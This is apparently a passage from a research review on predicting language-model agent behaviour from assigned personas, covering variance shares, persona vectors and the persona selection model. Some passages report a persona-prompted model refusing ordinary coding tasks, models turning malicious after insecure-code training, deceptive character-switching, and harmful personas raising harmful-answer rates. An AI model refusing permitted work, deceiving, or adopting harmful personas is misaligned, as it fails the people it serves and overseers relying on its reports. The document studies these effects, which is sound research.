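# Predicting what language-model agents will do from the identities assigned to them

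## What is being predicted, and from what information

Language-model agents are programs that carry out tasks, such as repairing software, booking hotels or approving purchases, by repeatedly asking a language model what to do next. Developers often give an agent an identity in a few lines of text, telling the model that it is, for example, a cautious purchasing officer or a customer with a tight budget, and they expect it to behave accordingly. If it does, someone who has read those lines should be able to predict the agent's actions better than someone who has not. How much better depends on what exactly the forecaster is trying to predict and what else the forecaster knows.

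### Models, agents and role descriptions

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that this draw is the usual reason ChatGPT gives different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens.

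An agent runs a language model in a loop, which *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes step by step. At each step, the model receives all the messages so far and generates a response, which may include a command to a tool, such as a database search. The tool's result is added to the messages, and the next step begins. A run is one complete execution, from the first prompt to the last action, and its trajectory is the sequence of actions and outputs. Because each step feeds into the next, a chance difference near the start stays in the model's input until the end.

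People write the first messages. Builders usually divide them into a system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and a user prompt, which holds the current request. According to *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), the system prompt sets out the model's role, its constraints and the format of its answers, and the agent sends it with every request. In the paper's small coding agent, Ark, the system prompt is 33 lines long, longer than the code for the agent's loop. The role description is the part of the prompt that assigns the identity, which may be a job, a character, traits or values. The persona is the character that this text describes.

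A role description is usually only one part of an agent's prompt. OpenDev, the coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), assembles its system prompt from many sections and puts the rules on identity and persona near the top, ahead of facts about the working environment. In the booking experiments of *Echoing* (2025), the system prompt opens with an identity statement, followed immediately by an instruction to maximise a utility score that represents the agent's commission, and then by other instructions and private preferences. If such an agent bargains hard, the cause may be the identity or the commission.

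The experiment in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) separates the ingredients more cleanly. There the system prompt consists of a persona statement about the agent's attitude to risk. The user prompt holds the instructions for the current phase, a table of all earlier rounds and the question for this round. The model gets nothing else. What comes out is therefore a draw from

P(output | model, role description, task, history),

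where "model" includes settings such as the temperature. A change to any of the four can change the probabilities. With all four fixed, the output can still differ from one draw to the next.

### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company has an agent that handles purchase orders. In each run, the agent receives one order, looks up the supplier, the price and the remaining budget, and then approves or declines the order. The builder runs the agent many times on the same order, with the same model and tools, under two role descriptions that differ in a single word. The agent approves the order in 70% of runs when the description contains "cautious" and in 90% when it contains "bold" instead.

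These percentages are behaviour rates, meaning the share of repeated runs in which an agent behaves in a given way. A behavioural forecast is a probability stated before the run, such as "70% that it will approve".

### Words, choices and rates

The most ambitious goal would be to predict the exact words of a run. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so it falls quickly as the text gets longer. If the forecaster always named the most likely next token, and that token always had a probability of 0.9, which is generous, the chance of getting 100 tokens right would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, and agents write thousands of tokens.

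Even complete knowledge of the prompt would not let a forecaster predict an agent's exact words. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories from agents that repaired software, with ten runs of each configuration. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median pair of runs on the same task first differed at the fifth token. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, only moved the median to token 56. Some variation remains at zero because the order of additions, and therefore the rounding, depends on how many requests the server handles together. *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* reports a test in which researchers at Thinking Machines sent one request 1,000 times and got 80 different texts, identical for the first 102 tokens. This limit matters little, since a company hardly cares whether its agent writes "let me check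 the budget" or "I will look at the budget first".

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) counts two runs of a model as the same when their final answers match, whatever the wording. This rule reduces an enormous number of possible texts to a few outcomes. For the purchasing agent there are two, approve and decline. But the choice in any one run is still a random draw. The best guess is "approve" for both the cautious and the bold agent, and it is wrong in 30% of the cautious agent's runs and 10% of the bold agent's. The role description changes the approval rate by 20 percentage points but doesn't change the best guess.

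Real agents doing office work can vary much more than this from run to run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on commercial business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A forecast of a single score could therefore be accurate for one run and far off for another.

The behaviour rate is the most tractable of the three targets, because it is a property of the set-up and chance affects only its measurement. With *n* independent runs and a true rate *q*, the standard error of the measured rate is the square root of *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*. For the cautious agent, this is about 14 percentage points with 10 runs and under 5 with 100. Ten runs of each purchasing agent would often be too few to show clearly that the "bold" and "cautious" rates differ, whereas 100 of each would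 almost always be enough.

An agent's average score can be stable across runs while its individual outcomes vary. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one configuration five times. The overall quality index, on a scale from 0 to 100, had a mean of 67.28 and a standard deviation of only 0.94. But 16 of the 32 combinations of scenario and persona behind the index passed the formal check in some runs and failed it in others. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that, for agents that operate websites, two runs over a set of tasks can have nearly the same success rate but different outcomes on many of the tasks.

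These steady averages pool many different tasks, which smooths out much of the variation, so they do not show that anyone could have predicted the rate on a particular task. Even a correct rate helps little when only one run matters. If a company lets the cautious agent decide once on a very large order, the forecaster can only give the company the 70% rate as a probability.

### What the forecaster may know

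Forecasters differ in what they have in front of them. For the purchasing agent, the possibilities run from least to most roughly as follows:

- The role description alone. The forecaster has read "a cautious purchasing officer" and knows nothing about the order.
- The task as well. The forecaster also knows the order, the tools and the company's rules.
- The model's identity. The forecaster knows which language model runs the agent, and perhaps how that model tends to behave.
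- Past runs. The forecaster has a record of what this agent, or one much like it, did before.

Nobody could predict a 70% approval rate from the word "cautious" alone. The same agent might approve nearly every order for printer paper from the usual supplier and hardly any for machinery from an unknown one. We can infer little more from the word than that approvals should be rarer than under "bold". Predicting the rate also requires knowing the task, which gives a starting estimate, and the model, because the same prompt produces different probabilities in different models.

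A forecaster who has seen past runs of exactly the same set-up needs little other information. If the agent has approved the same order in 35 of 50 runs, the forecaster can predict a 70% chance of approval without reading the role description, because the record already reflects the description's effect. The description is useful when there is no such record, such as when the agent is new or the builder has just changed the wording. A fair test should therefore measure how much the description improves the forecast when added to what the forecaster already knows.

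Most records describe cases other than the one being predicted, and how well they carry over varies. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), researchers withheld some of a model's actions and predicted them from its other responses. The predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation for highly capable models, but the relationships were weak and noisy for less capable ones. Predictions are less accurate when models forecast their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that the correlation between predicted and measured behaviour rates was 0.04 when a model had only a description of the situation, 0.19 when it also had its own measured history, and 0.24 when it had the exact test questions.

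Prediction from past behaviour is also limited in principle, because the record only partly determines what an agent will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this for an agent that always takes the action its internal model of the world rates best, even assuming that the model is correct about the effects of actions in the setting where the agent was observed. In the paper's example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and the new patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models fit every past observation equally well. In one, the first treatment would succeed for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first would succeed for 80% and the second for 40%. The system would choose a different treatment depending on which model it had, and an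 observer could not work out which from any amount of data from the old setting.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable when the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable when only one action remains. Both definitions apply to an idealised optimiser, which a language model may not be. Even so, the purchasing agent's long record with familiar suppliers may be little help in predicting its first order from a new one.

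### Predicting an agent and predicting a person

Many researchers give models identities to predict what people would do, using the agent as a stand-in for the person. *General Social Agents* (2025), for example, describes the potential to predict human behaviour in new settings as the great promise of AI agents. Such work succeeds when the agent's answers match people's, whereas a forecast about an agent succeeds when it matches what the agent itself does.

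Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of such stand-ins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started from a panel of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions on their demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Of these, 1,784 took part in 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, including willingness to share a news article and attitudes to hiring by algorithm. The researchers made a "digital twin" of each participant by putting the person's earlier answers (about 128,000 characters) into a prompt for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and telling the model to answer as that person would. Person and twin then got the same questions.

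For each outcome, Peng and colleagues computed the correlation, across people, between the human answers and the twins' answers. It averaged 0.197, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Twins given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.145. Peng and colleagues also measured how close each twin's answer was to its own person's. The full twins scored 0.748 out of 1, and the same model with no personal information scored 0.734. Other base models, including the newer Gemini 3 Pro, did not do significantly better.

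The 0.197 figure comes from comparing twins with the people they are based on, not with forecasts of the twins' answers, so it does not show that agents behave unpredictably under an assigned identity. If every twin gave the same answer to a question, the answers would be useless for telling people apart, but anyone who had seen a few twins could predict the rest. This nearly happened when the twins reported their fathers' education, with almost 100% answering that their father had only completed high school.

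The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of the model without personal information (a distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they were supposed to represent (0.252). Knowing how the model answers without personal information would therefore have helped a forecaster predict the twins' answers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports that, on classic tests of biased judgement, its twins behaved more like *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory, than like people.

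Regular behaviour may still surprise people. Peng and colleagues asked 68 respondents, mostly academics, managers and students, to forecast five of the experiments. The respondents saw the average answers of people and of twins in the control condition and estimated both averages in the treatment condition. The true effect of the treatment fell within the 95% confidence interval of the forecasts in all five experiments for people, but fell outside it in three for twins. The sample of experiments is small, and the respondents forecast averages over many twins, not the behaviour rate of a single agent. One plausible explanation for the three misses is that the respondents reasoned about the twins as they would about people, which is also the natural way to read a phrase like "a cautious purchasing officer".

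## How a role description changes what a model does

A role description is part of the text that a language model continues. A phrase like "a cautious purchasing officer" can change whether an agent approves an order because of what the model has to learn to predict text well.

### Inferring who is speaking

Authors have different beliefs and aims, which affect what they write. A program that predicts text therefore predicts more accurately if it can infer from the opening lines what kind of author wrote them, even when the text doesn't name the author.

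*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia. Type A authors believed one set of statements, type B authors believed another, and type O authors believed both sets, contradictions included. Each type wrote about a third of the articles, and the articles carried no author labels. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 articles, then had it generate new ones. Of these, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted type B, and 36% fitted only type O. A simple classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for type A articles, the network produced type A text 89% of the time.

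A few words in the prompt can have the same effect in a large model. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a scene in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects both to fall at the same rate. When it described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first. Andreas warns that real models infer authors much less cleanly than the toy network does.

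In 2022, a writer known as janus proposed thinking of a language model as a simulator, which can produce many characters without being any of them. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies this idea to chatbots. It compares a chatbot to an improvising performer, because it doesn't settle on one well-defined character in advance, and illustrates this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. The chatbot never chose an object unless it wrote one down somewhere. A role description narrows the range of possible characters just as the answers narrow the range of possible objects, and the text that follows narrows it further.

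### A weighted sum over characters

In symbols, the account is

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(character | prompt) · P(output | character, prompt),

where the sum runs over all the characters the model could portray. The first factor is the weight that a character has once the model has processed the prompt. The second is the probability that this character would produce the output. *R²A* (2026), a paper on learning personas for language models, uses the same formula with an integral in place of the sum, and its names for the two factors are persona selection and persona realization. The formula describes behaviour. It doesn't require the model to contain a list of characters or to compute the two factors separately.

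Suppose the purchasing agent could be only one of two characters. A strict officer approves the order in 60% of runs, and an obliging officer always approves it. If the description contains no adjective and the two are equally likely, the approval rate is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.80.

Now the builder adds the word "cautious". Suppose that this word is three times as likely to appear in a description of a strict officer as in one of an obliging officer. By Bayes' rule, the odds move from 1:1 to 3:1, so the weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the approval rate is

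0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.70.

If "bold" favours the obliging officer by the same ratio, the rate under "bold" is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 1.00 = 0.90. The two rates are the 70% and 90% in the purchasing example. The adjective changed the weights but not the officers' habits.

The agent's own actions also become evidence about its character, because they stay in the input. Suppose the "cautious" agent handles a second, similar order in the same run. If it declined the first, it must be the strict officer, since the obliging one never declines, and the chance that it approves the second falls to 60%. If it approved the first, the chance rises to about 74%. A single character who approved each order independently 70% of the time would approve first orders at the same rate, but its first decision would not change the chance that it approves the second. A forecaster who has seen only first orders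 cannot distinguish these two cases.

A role description can therefore fail to produce the behavior its author wanted for two reasons. The model may give little weight to the character the author intended, or it may portray that character but have it act in a way the author didn't expect.

### The assistant as the default character

Companies usually train a language model in two stages before releasing it. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, they train it further on conversations and reinforce the answers they prefer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, chatbot users are mostly dealing with this character. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit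 the underlying idea to earlier writers, including Andreas, janus and Shanahan.

In the formula, post-training gives the Assistant a large weight before the model processes any role description. Unless a description of a purchasing officer overcomes that weight, the model still acts as the Assistant, but with a purchasing job.

Some of the best evidence comes from what models learn beyond their training examples. When researchers train a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also starts to say, in conversations unrelated to code, that it wants to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by pointing out that a malicious person would slip flaws into someone's program, and would do other malicious things too. The broad change does not occur if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it is then only a sign of obedience. This difference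 is hard to explain without something like an inferred character, since the code is essentially the same in both cases.

In another experiment, closer to a role description, researchers trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German, without any examples of it doing so. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, even though the prompt did not mention the language. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a related effect, in which assistants pick up traits from human characters who resemble them.

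Some behaviour fits the theory less well. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, which few educated people would do. Marks and colleagues reply that a model can try to portray a competent character but lack the ability, just as a novelist who is bad at physics will write a physicist who gets physics wrong. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can always attribute a wrong prediction to the model's lack of ability.

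They also report an experiment that counts against the simplest version of their account. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin and would ask for a harmless probability exercise on heads or help with poisoning a city's water on tails. The model had to continue the message, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, the same model before post-training typically gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's, so a post-trained model is more than a neutral predictor with one favoured character.

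Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. They raise the possibility that post-training teaches a model to switch characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray a liar, or it could learn to switch from a well-informed character to one whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, neither character lies, but the system as a whole is deceptive. A forecaster who understood the well-informed character perfectly would still mispredict the model's answer about the Olympics.

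A further objection concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers have a model attempt tasks many times and strengthen whatever behavior earned a reward. Persona selection assumes that post-training mostly draws on characters the model already knows, but heavy reinforcement learning might reshape the Assistant until it resembles no one in the pre-training text. For instance, if leaving out an awkward fact often helps to complete a task, the model might still describe itself as honest while its idea of honesty shifts to allow such omissions. Its character would still be consistent, but people could no longer predict its actions by asking what an honest assistant would do. The essay *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* goes further and calls persona theory an incomplete model of how AI behaves today.

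Marks and colleagues accept that larger-scale post-training could make their account less accurate. They point out that reinforcement learning alone, without human games, has produced superhuman chess programs. Their impression was that the account had not become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they offer no measurement of this. It is still unclear how accurate the account is for models trained with much more reinforcement learning, so forecasters should check it on each new model.

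### Persona vectors

The evidence so far comes from models' outputs. Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token. We can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A persona vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to a trait.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. For "evil", they prompted a model to continue text about an evil character and about a harmless one. A second model filtered out continuations that were incoherent or did not show the intended trait. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other. To test the vector, they added it to the model's activations while it answered neutral questions, and its answers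 became more evil.

They repeated this at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model. Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pre-training, and vectors from pre-training still worked on the finished assistant. This supports the claim that post-training draws on traits the model already represents. But the traits developed at different speeds, and the humour vector had barely any effect even at the end of pre-training.

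Earlier research that Marks and colleagues summarise found that system prompts, examples in the prompt and further training all move a model along the same internal persona vectors. These vectors also show that a trait can vary in degree, which the two-officer example leaves out. The word "cautious" might make the model somewhat more cautious instead of raising the odds that it plays one fixed cautious character.

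In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play a much larger set of 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. It took 4 to 19 dimensions, depending on the model, to capture 70% of the variation among roles. The main dimension ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as consultant and reviewer, with the default Assistant near the consultant end.

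Many job titles a company might give an agent are also near that end. Lu and colleagues found that models typically took on such jobs while still identifying themselves as AI. When Qwen 3 32B was told that it was a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. A model told that it is a "purchasing officer" may likewise often still act as the Assistant, in which case the Assistant's usual habits are a better guide to its behavior than those of human purchasing officers.

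Some descriptions do overcome the default. When Lu and colleagues used prompts that assign a persona likely to go along with harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.5–4.5% to 65–89%, depending on the model. Pushing the activations back towards the Assistant reduced the rate significantly, which is good evidence that this dimension affects behaviour and doesn't merely reflect it.

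Distance from the Assistant is a crude predictor. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from it, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, note that the evidence for a space with so few dimensions comes from a single study of fairly small open models. They also argue that a role can be shallower than a persona. In research they review, a helpful assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests, while a model with a more deeply induced Voldemort persona did not. An agent that sounds convincingly like its character may therefore still act like the Assistant when asked for something harmful.

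### What the model fills in

A role description a few lines long cannot specify what an agent will do on every task, so the model fills in the rest from what it has learned about people who fit the description. A forecaster has to guess what the model will fill in, and may miss consequences that whoever wrote the description never thought of.

Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) came across such a case in a study of programming, *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*. They wrote biographies of three fictional people: Maya, a senior engineer who likes well-structured code; Ron, a minimalist engineer from small startups; and Linnea, a research librarian. The system prompt contained either one of these biographies or a neutral text. None of these texts said how to write code.

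The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model attempted 12 tasks five times under each of the four prompts, for a total of 480 responses. Each task was to repair, restructure or write a program and return a complete block of code. The researchers scored correctness as the share of automatic test cases that the code passed.

Linnea was a control. Her biography was as long as the others but had no engineering content, and the researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that her results would match those of the neutral prompt.

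| System prompt | Opus: length | Opus: correctness | GPT-5.5: length | GPT-5.5: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | baseline | 0.92 | baseline | 0.97 |
| Maya | +16% | 0.87 | −3% | 0.96 |
| Ron | −30% | 0.90 | −25% | 0.96 |
| Linnea | −20% | 0.67 | −9% | 0.95 |

(Length is the number of characters in the response, compared with the same model under the neutral prompt.)

The control had the largest effect on correctness in the study, but only for one model. In 55 of its 60 responses as Linnea, Opus included a disclaimer, such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer". Twelve responses contained no code. In one of these, Opus suggested that the user had come to the wrong desk and offered to find books on data structures. GPT-5.5 produced no disclaimers or refusals in 59 responses (the researchers excluded one that hit the length limit).

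The refusals account for most of the fall in correctness. A response without code scored zero, and if the 12 refusals had scored the neutral prompt's average, the overall score would have been about 0.86 instead of 0.67. Opus refused in all five runs of two tasks and in two of the five runs of a third. All three tasks asked for a new program, and Opus never refused to repair or restructure an existing one. The average refusal rate of 20% would have been a poor forecast for any particular task, although five runs per task give only rough rates.

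Salomon and colleagues' pre-registered test found that the personas affected the two models' output length differently (p ≈ 0.00003, or 0.008 with six cut-off responses included). They had also chosen the measure that showed the fall in Opus's correctness in advance. But the difference between the models in correctness was no longer statistically significant when a follow-up analysis accounted for responses to the same task being related (p = 0.116). The counts of disclaimers and refusals are exploratory, since the researchers defined them after noticing the behaviour. The difference between 55 in 60 and 0 in 59 is far too large to be due to chance, but it comes from one librarian persona and two models, and we don't know whether other professions would have the same effect.

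Ron's biography states that his code is usually shorter than his teammates', and both models wrote much less when given it. Linnea's biography, by contrast, doesn't mention code or declining work, and only Opus behaved as if it did. This suggests that forecasters can be more confident about habits a description states than about those it implies, though one study is weak evidence for a general rule.

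It is unclear why the models differed. GPT-5.5 may have given little weight to the librarian character, or it may have portrayed a librarian who can program. Salomon and colleagues suggest that a persona competes with the model's default helpfulness and often overrode it in Opus, but they did not measure this inside either model. Someone who had only Linnea's biography would have had to give both models the same probability of a disclaimer, which could not have been close to both 92% and 0%. One trial run of each model would probably have revealed the difference.

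## How much of the behaviour the persona accounts for

In the programming study, the librarian biography changed most of one model's responses and hardly affected the other model's. To compare such effects across experiments, researchers often calculate a variance share, the fraction of the variation in behaviour that one factor, such as the persona, accounts for. Published shares for personas range from more than 90% to almost nothing. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers measured and what else they varied.

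### Calculating a variance share

Suppose a researcher runs an agent under several personas and gives each run a score. The sum of the squared distances between the scores and their overall average is the total variation. If the researcher replaces each score with the average for its persona and adds up the squared distances again, the result is the variation between personas. Statisticians call the ratio eta squared:

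η² = variation between personas / total variation.

It is 0 when all personas have the same average score, and 1 when the persona fixes the score completely.

The purchasing agent approved an order in 70% of runs as "cautious" and in 90% as "bold". If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and both personas have the same number of runs, the overall average is 0.80 and the variance of the scores is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. Each persona's average is 0.10 away from the overall average, so the variance between personas is 0.10² = 0.01. The persona therefore accounts for 0.01/0.16, or about 6%, of the variance, and random variation between runs accounts for the other 94%. If the researcher instead averages many runs for each persona and analyses only the two approval rates, the averaging removes the random variation and the persona accounts for 100%.

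A second order in the example comes from an unknown supplier, and the agent approves it in 10% of runs as "cautious" and in 30% as "bold". The adjective still changes the approval rate by 20 percentage points for each order. But with both orders included, the four approval rates differ mainly because of the supplier, and the persona accounts for only 10% of their variance. Among single runs, the persona accounts for 4% of the variance, the order for 36% and chance for 60%.

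The adjective has the same effect in all four calculations, but the share of the variation it accounts for ranges from 4% to 100%. A share therefore means little unless readers also know what else varied and whether the researchers averaged over runs first.

Experiments with several language models and several versions of each prompt often use an equation such as

Y = μ + α + β + γ + ε.

Here Y is the score, μ the overall average, α the shift for the persona, β the shift for the language model, γ the shift for the wording, and ε whatever is left. Statisticians call this a mixed model because it estimates a separate shift for each persona but treats the language models and wordings as samples from larger populations. The persona's share is the variance of the persona shifts divided by the total variance. The equation gives each language model the same shift under every persona, so if a persona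 affects one language model much more than another, as in the librarian's case, the difference ends up in ε.

Both methods can also count chance differences as effects of the persona. If *k* personas have no effect at all, their averages will still differ a little, and with *n* runs in total η² will be about (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1). Researchers can guard against this by calculating each persona's average from one part of the data and using it to predict the rest.

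### The paraphrase control

A role description adds words to the prompt as well as a persona, and models often react to changes of wording that are irrelevant to the task. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) controlled for this. They gave seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, one-line descriptions of 162 personas, in categories such as occupation, religion and political ideology. They also gave the models 30 control personas, which were "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it. Since the paraphrases mean the same thing, differences in the models' behaviour across them show how much the wording alone matters, and only variation beyond that is evidence that the persona has an effect.

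Results varied more across the real personas than across the paraphrases for every model and dataset, and the paraphrases mostly gave results close to those with no persona. On questions about popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by 38.56 percentage points between the best persona (an asexual person) and the worst (a person with a fascist ideology). Averaged over three sets of questions, the gap was 20.77 points for GPT-3.5 and 4.58 for GPT-4, the smallest of the seven models. These best-to-worst gaps overstate the typical effect, because 162 personas are bound to include some unusual ones.

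The control also shows that a statistically significant result may mean little. Luz de Araujo and Roth had the models answer questionnaires on seven attitudes, such as empathy and traditionalism, which gave 49 combinations of model and attitude. The choice of persona made a statistically significant difference in 44 of them, but the choice among paraphrases of "helpful assistant" also did in 35.

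The wording of a persona can substantially change how often a model refuses. Gemma-7b refused 28.73% of requests when assigned the persona "black person" and 3.00% when assigned "african-american person". GPT-4 was three times as likely to refuse attitude questions when assigned "homosexual person" as when assigned "gay person". Paraphrasing a neutral prompt does not measure this effect, so a stricter test would also paraphrase each persona.

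### Questionnaires about the assigned trait

The persona accounts for the highest shares of behaviour in an experiment by Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026). *Stable Personas* told seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, that they were adults with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. It used three versions of each persona: a description in words, a paraphrase of it, and a set of ratings out of 7. A further group of runs had no persona.

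In each run, the model described a typical workday in the first person and filled in a 12-item questionnaire about its ADHD symptoms, scored from 0 to 36. Three other language-model instances then rated the description on the observer version of the questionnaire without seeing the persona. As a check, five psychologists rated 20 of the descriptions, and their average ratings agreed closely with the models'.

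| Persona | Self-report: mean (standard deviation) | Observer rating: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 (4.45) | 2.19 (1.75) |
| Low | 1.22 (1.51) | 0.35 (1.88) |
| Moderate | 18.5 (3.99) | 15.6 (3.82) |
| High | 29.0 (2.59) | 20.0 (2.71) |

Across 3,473 runs, the persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and 89.5% in observer ratings. The choice of language model accounted for 0.3% in self-reports and 2.6% in observer ratings, and the version of the prompt for less than 1% in each. About 7% of the variance in each was unexplained.

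This is close to the easiest possible test of a persona. The text for the high level says that the person regularly makes careless mistakes, loses focus and interrupts others, and the questionnaire covers symptoms of the same disorder. To get a high score, the model only has to restate its prompt as numbers. The workday description is a somewhat harder test, because its instructions do not mention symptoms. But it still doesn't show whether an agent that writes about missing a deadline would miss one when given a real task.

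The tiny share for the version of the prompt is also misleading, because the effect of the version depends on the persona. On a 36-point scale, self-reports under the moderate persona averaged 15.1 with the numerical version and 21.1 with the description in words. Under the high persona, the numerical version gave the higher average, 30.1 against 28.2. The equation applies a single shift per version to all personas, so these opposite differences largely cancel. Forecasting a moderate persona's score would still require knowing which version the model had received.

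The runs without a persona give another reason to distrust self-reports. In these runs, the self-reports indicated a middling level of symptoms (14.7 points), but the models' workday descriptions showed hardly any.

In a second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues tested whether the persona lasts through a conversation. They had each model talk for 18 turns with a neutral partner who only asked simple follow-up questions, and measured the symptoms after turns 6, 12 and 18. Between the first and last measurements, self-reports under the high persona rose by 0.2 points, while observer ratings fell by 3.5, from 17.5 to 14.0. Under the moderate persona, self-reports did not change and observer ratings fell by 2.4. Observer ratings under the high persona fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 but only 1.6 for Claude.

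The models could evidently still report the assigned traits when they were displaying them less, but whether the persona itself had weakened is less clear. The conversations may have drifted to topics with fewer openings for symptoms, or the raters may have judged longer texts differently. The persona still accounted for 80.3% of the variance in observer ratings and the turn for 1.3%, because a fall of 3.5 points is small next to the gap between the low and high personas. However, using a high-persona agent's rating at turn 6 as the prediction for turn 18 would overestimate the final score by a quarter.

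### Recognising a persona from its writing

A persona is harder to detect when an agent writes freely than when it is asked about its traits. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated a social network on which agents posted and commented. They took the personas from Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and each prompt contained an agent's name, biography and up to five of its earlier posts. Five open models took turns playing the same personas, so the researchers could separate the persona's effect from the model's.

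They then trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences in 145,090 posts and comments. It identified which of 43 personas had written a new text 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance, and which of the five models had written it 92% of the time, against 20% by chance. One text was therefore usually enough to identify the model but not the persona. The persona result is a larger multiple of chance, at 14 times against fewer than 5, but only because there were more personas to choose from.

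The classifier also identified the models with 90% accuracy when they played personas absent from its training data. Roytburg and Ippolito then averaged the texts for each pairing of model and persona. For 92% of the pairings, the most similar other pairing was the same model playing a different persona.

Single posts are short, though, and may not touch on anything distinctive about the persona. When the researchers pooled all of an agent's posts from a run, three of their four methods identified the persona with 73–83% accuracy, about as well as they identified the model. The fourth method, which used only style, identified the model 76% of the time but the persona only 22% of the time. This suggests that the persona mostly affected what the agents wrote about, while the model mostly affected how they wrote. A forecaster who knows the persona might predict an agent's topics fairly well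 but its tone poorly.

Roytburg and Ippolito also found that, in networks with two models, the persona accounted for 8.6% of the variance in the number of comments an agent's posts attracted, and the agent's own model for 10.2%. In networks with four models, the persona's share was 5.6% and the model's 31.7%. Even the 5.6% was probably noise, because with 43 personas and 838 observations, a share of about 5% would be expected if personas had no effect. On held-out data, the model's share was still 32%, but the persona's was −7%, meaning that the persona predicted the number of comments worse than the average did. The number of comments depends on other agents' reactions, so it is weaker evidence about the agent's own behaviour than the text is.

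### Choices in games and tests

Personas affect models' choices less consistently than their self-descriptions. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the two directly in 12 models, from small versions of Llama and Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers used three established ways of writing persona prompts to give the models either an agreeable persona or one with strong self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals.

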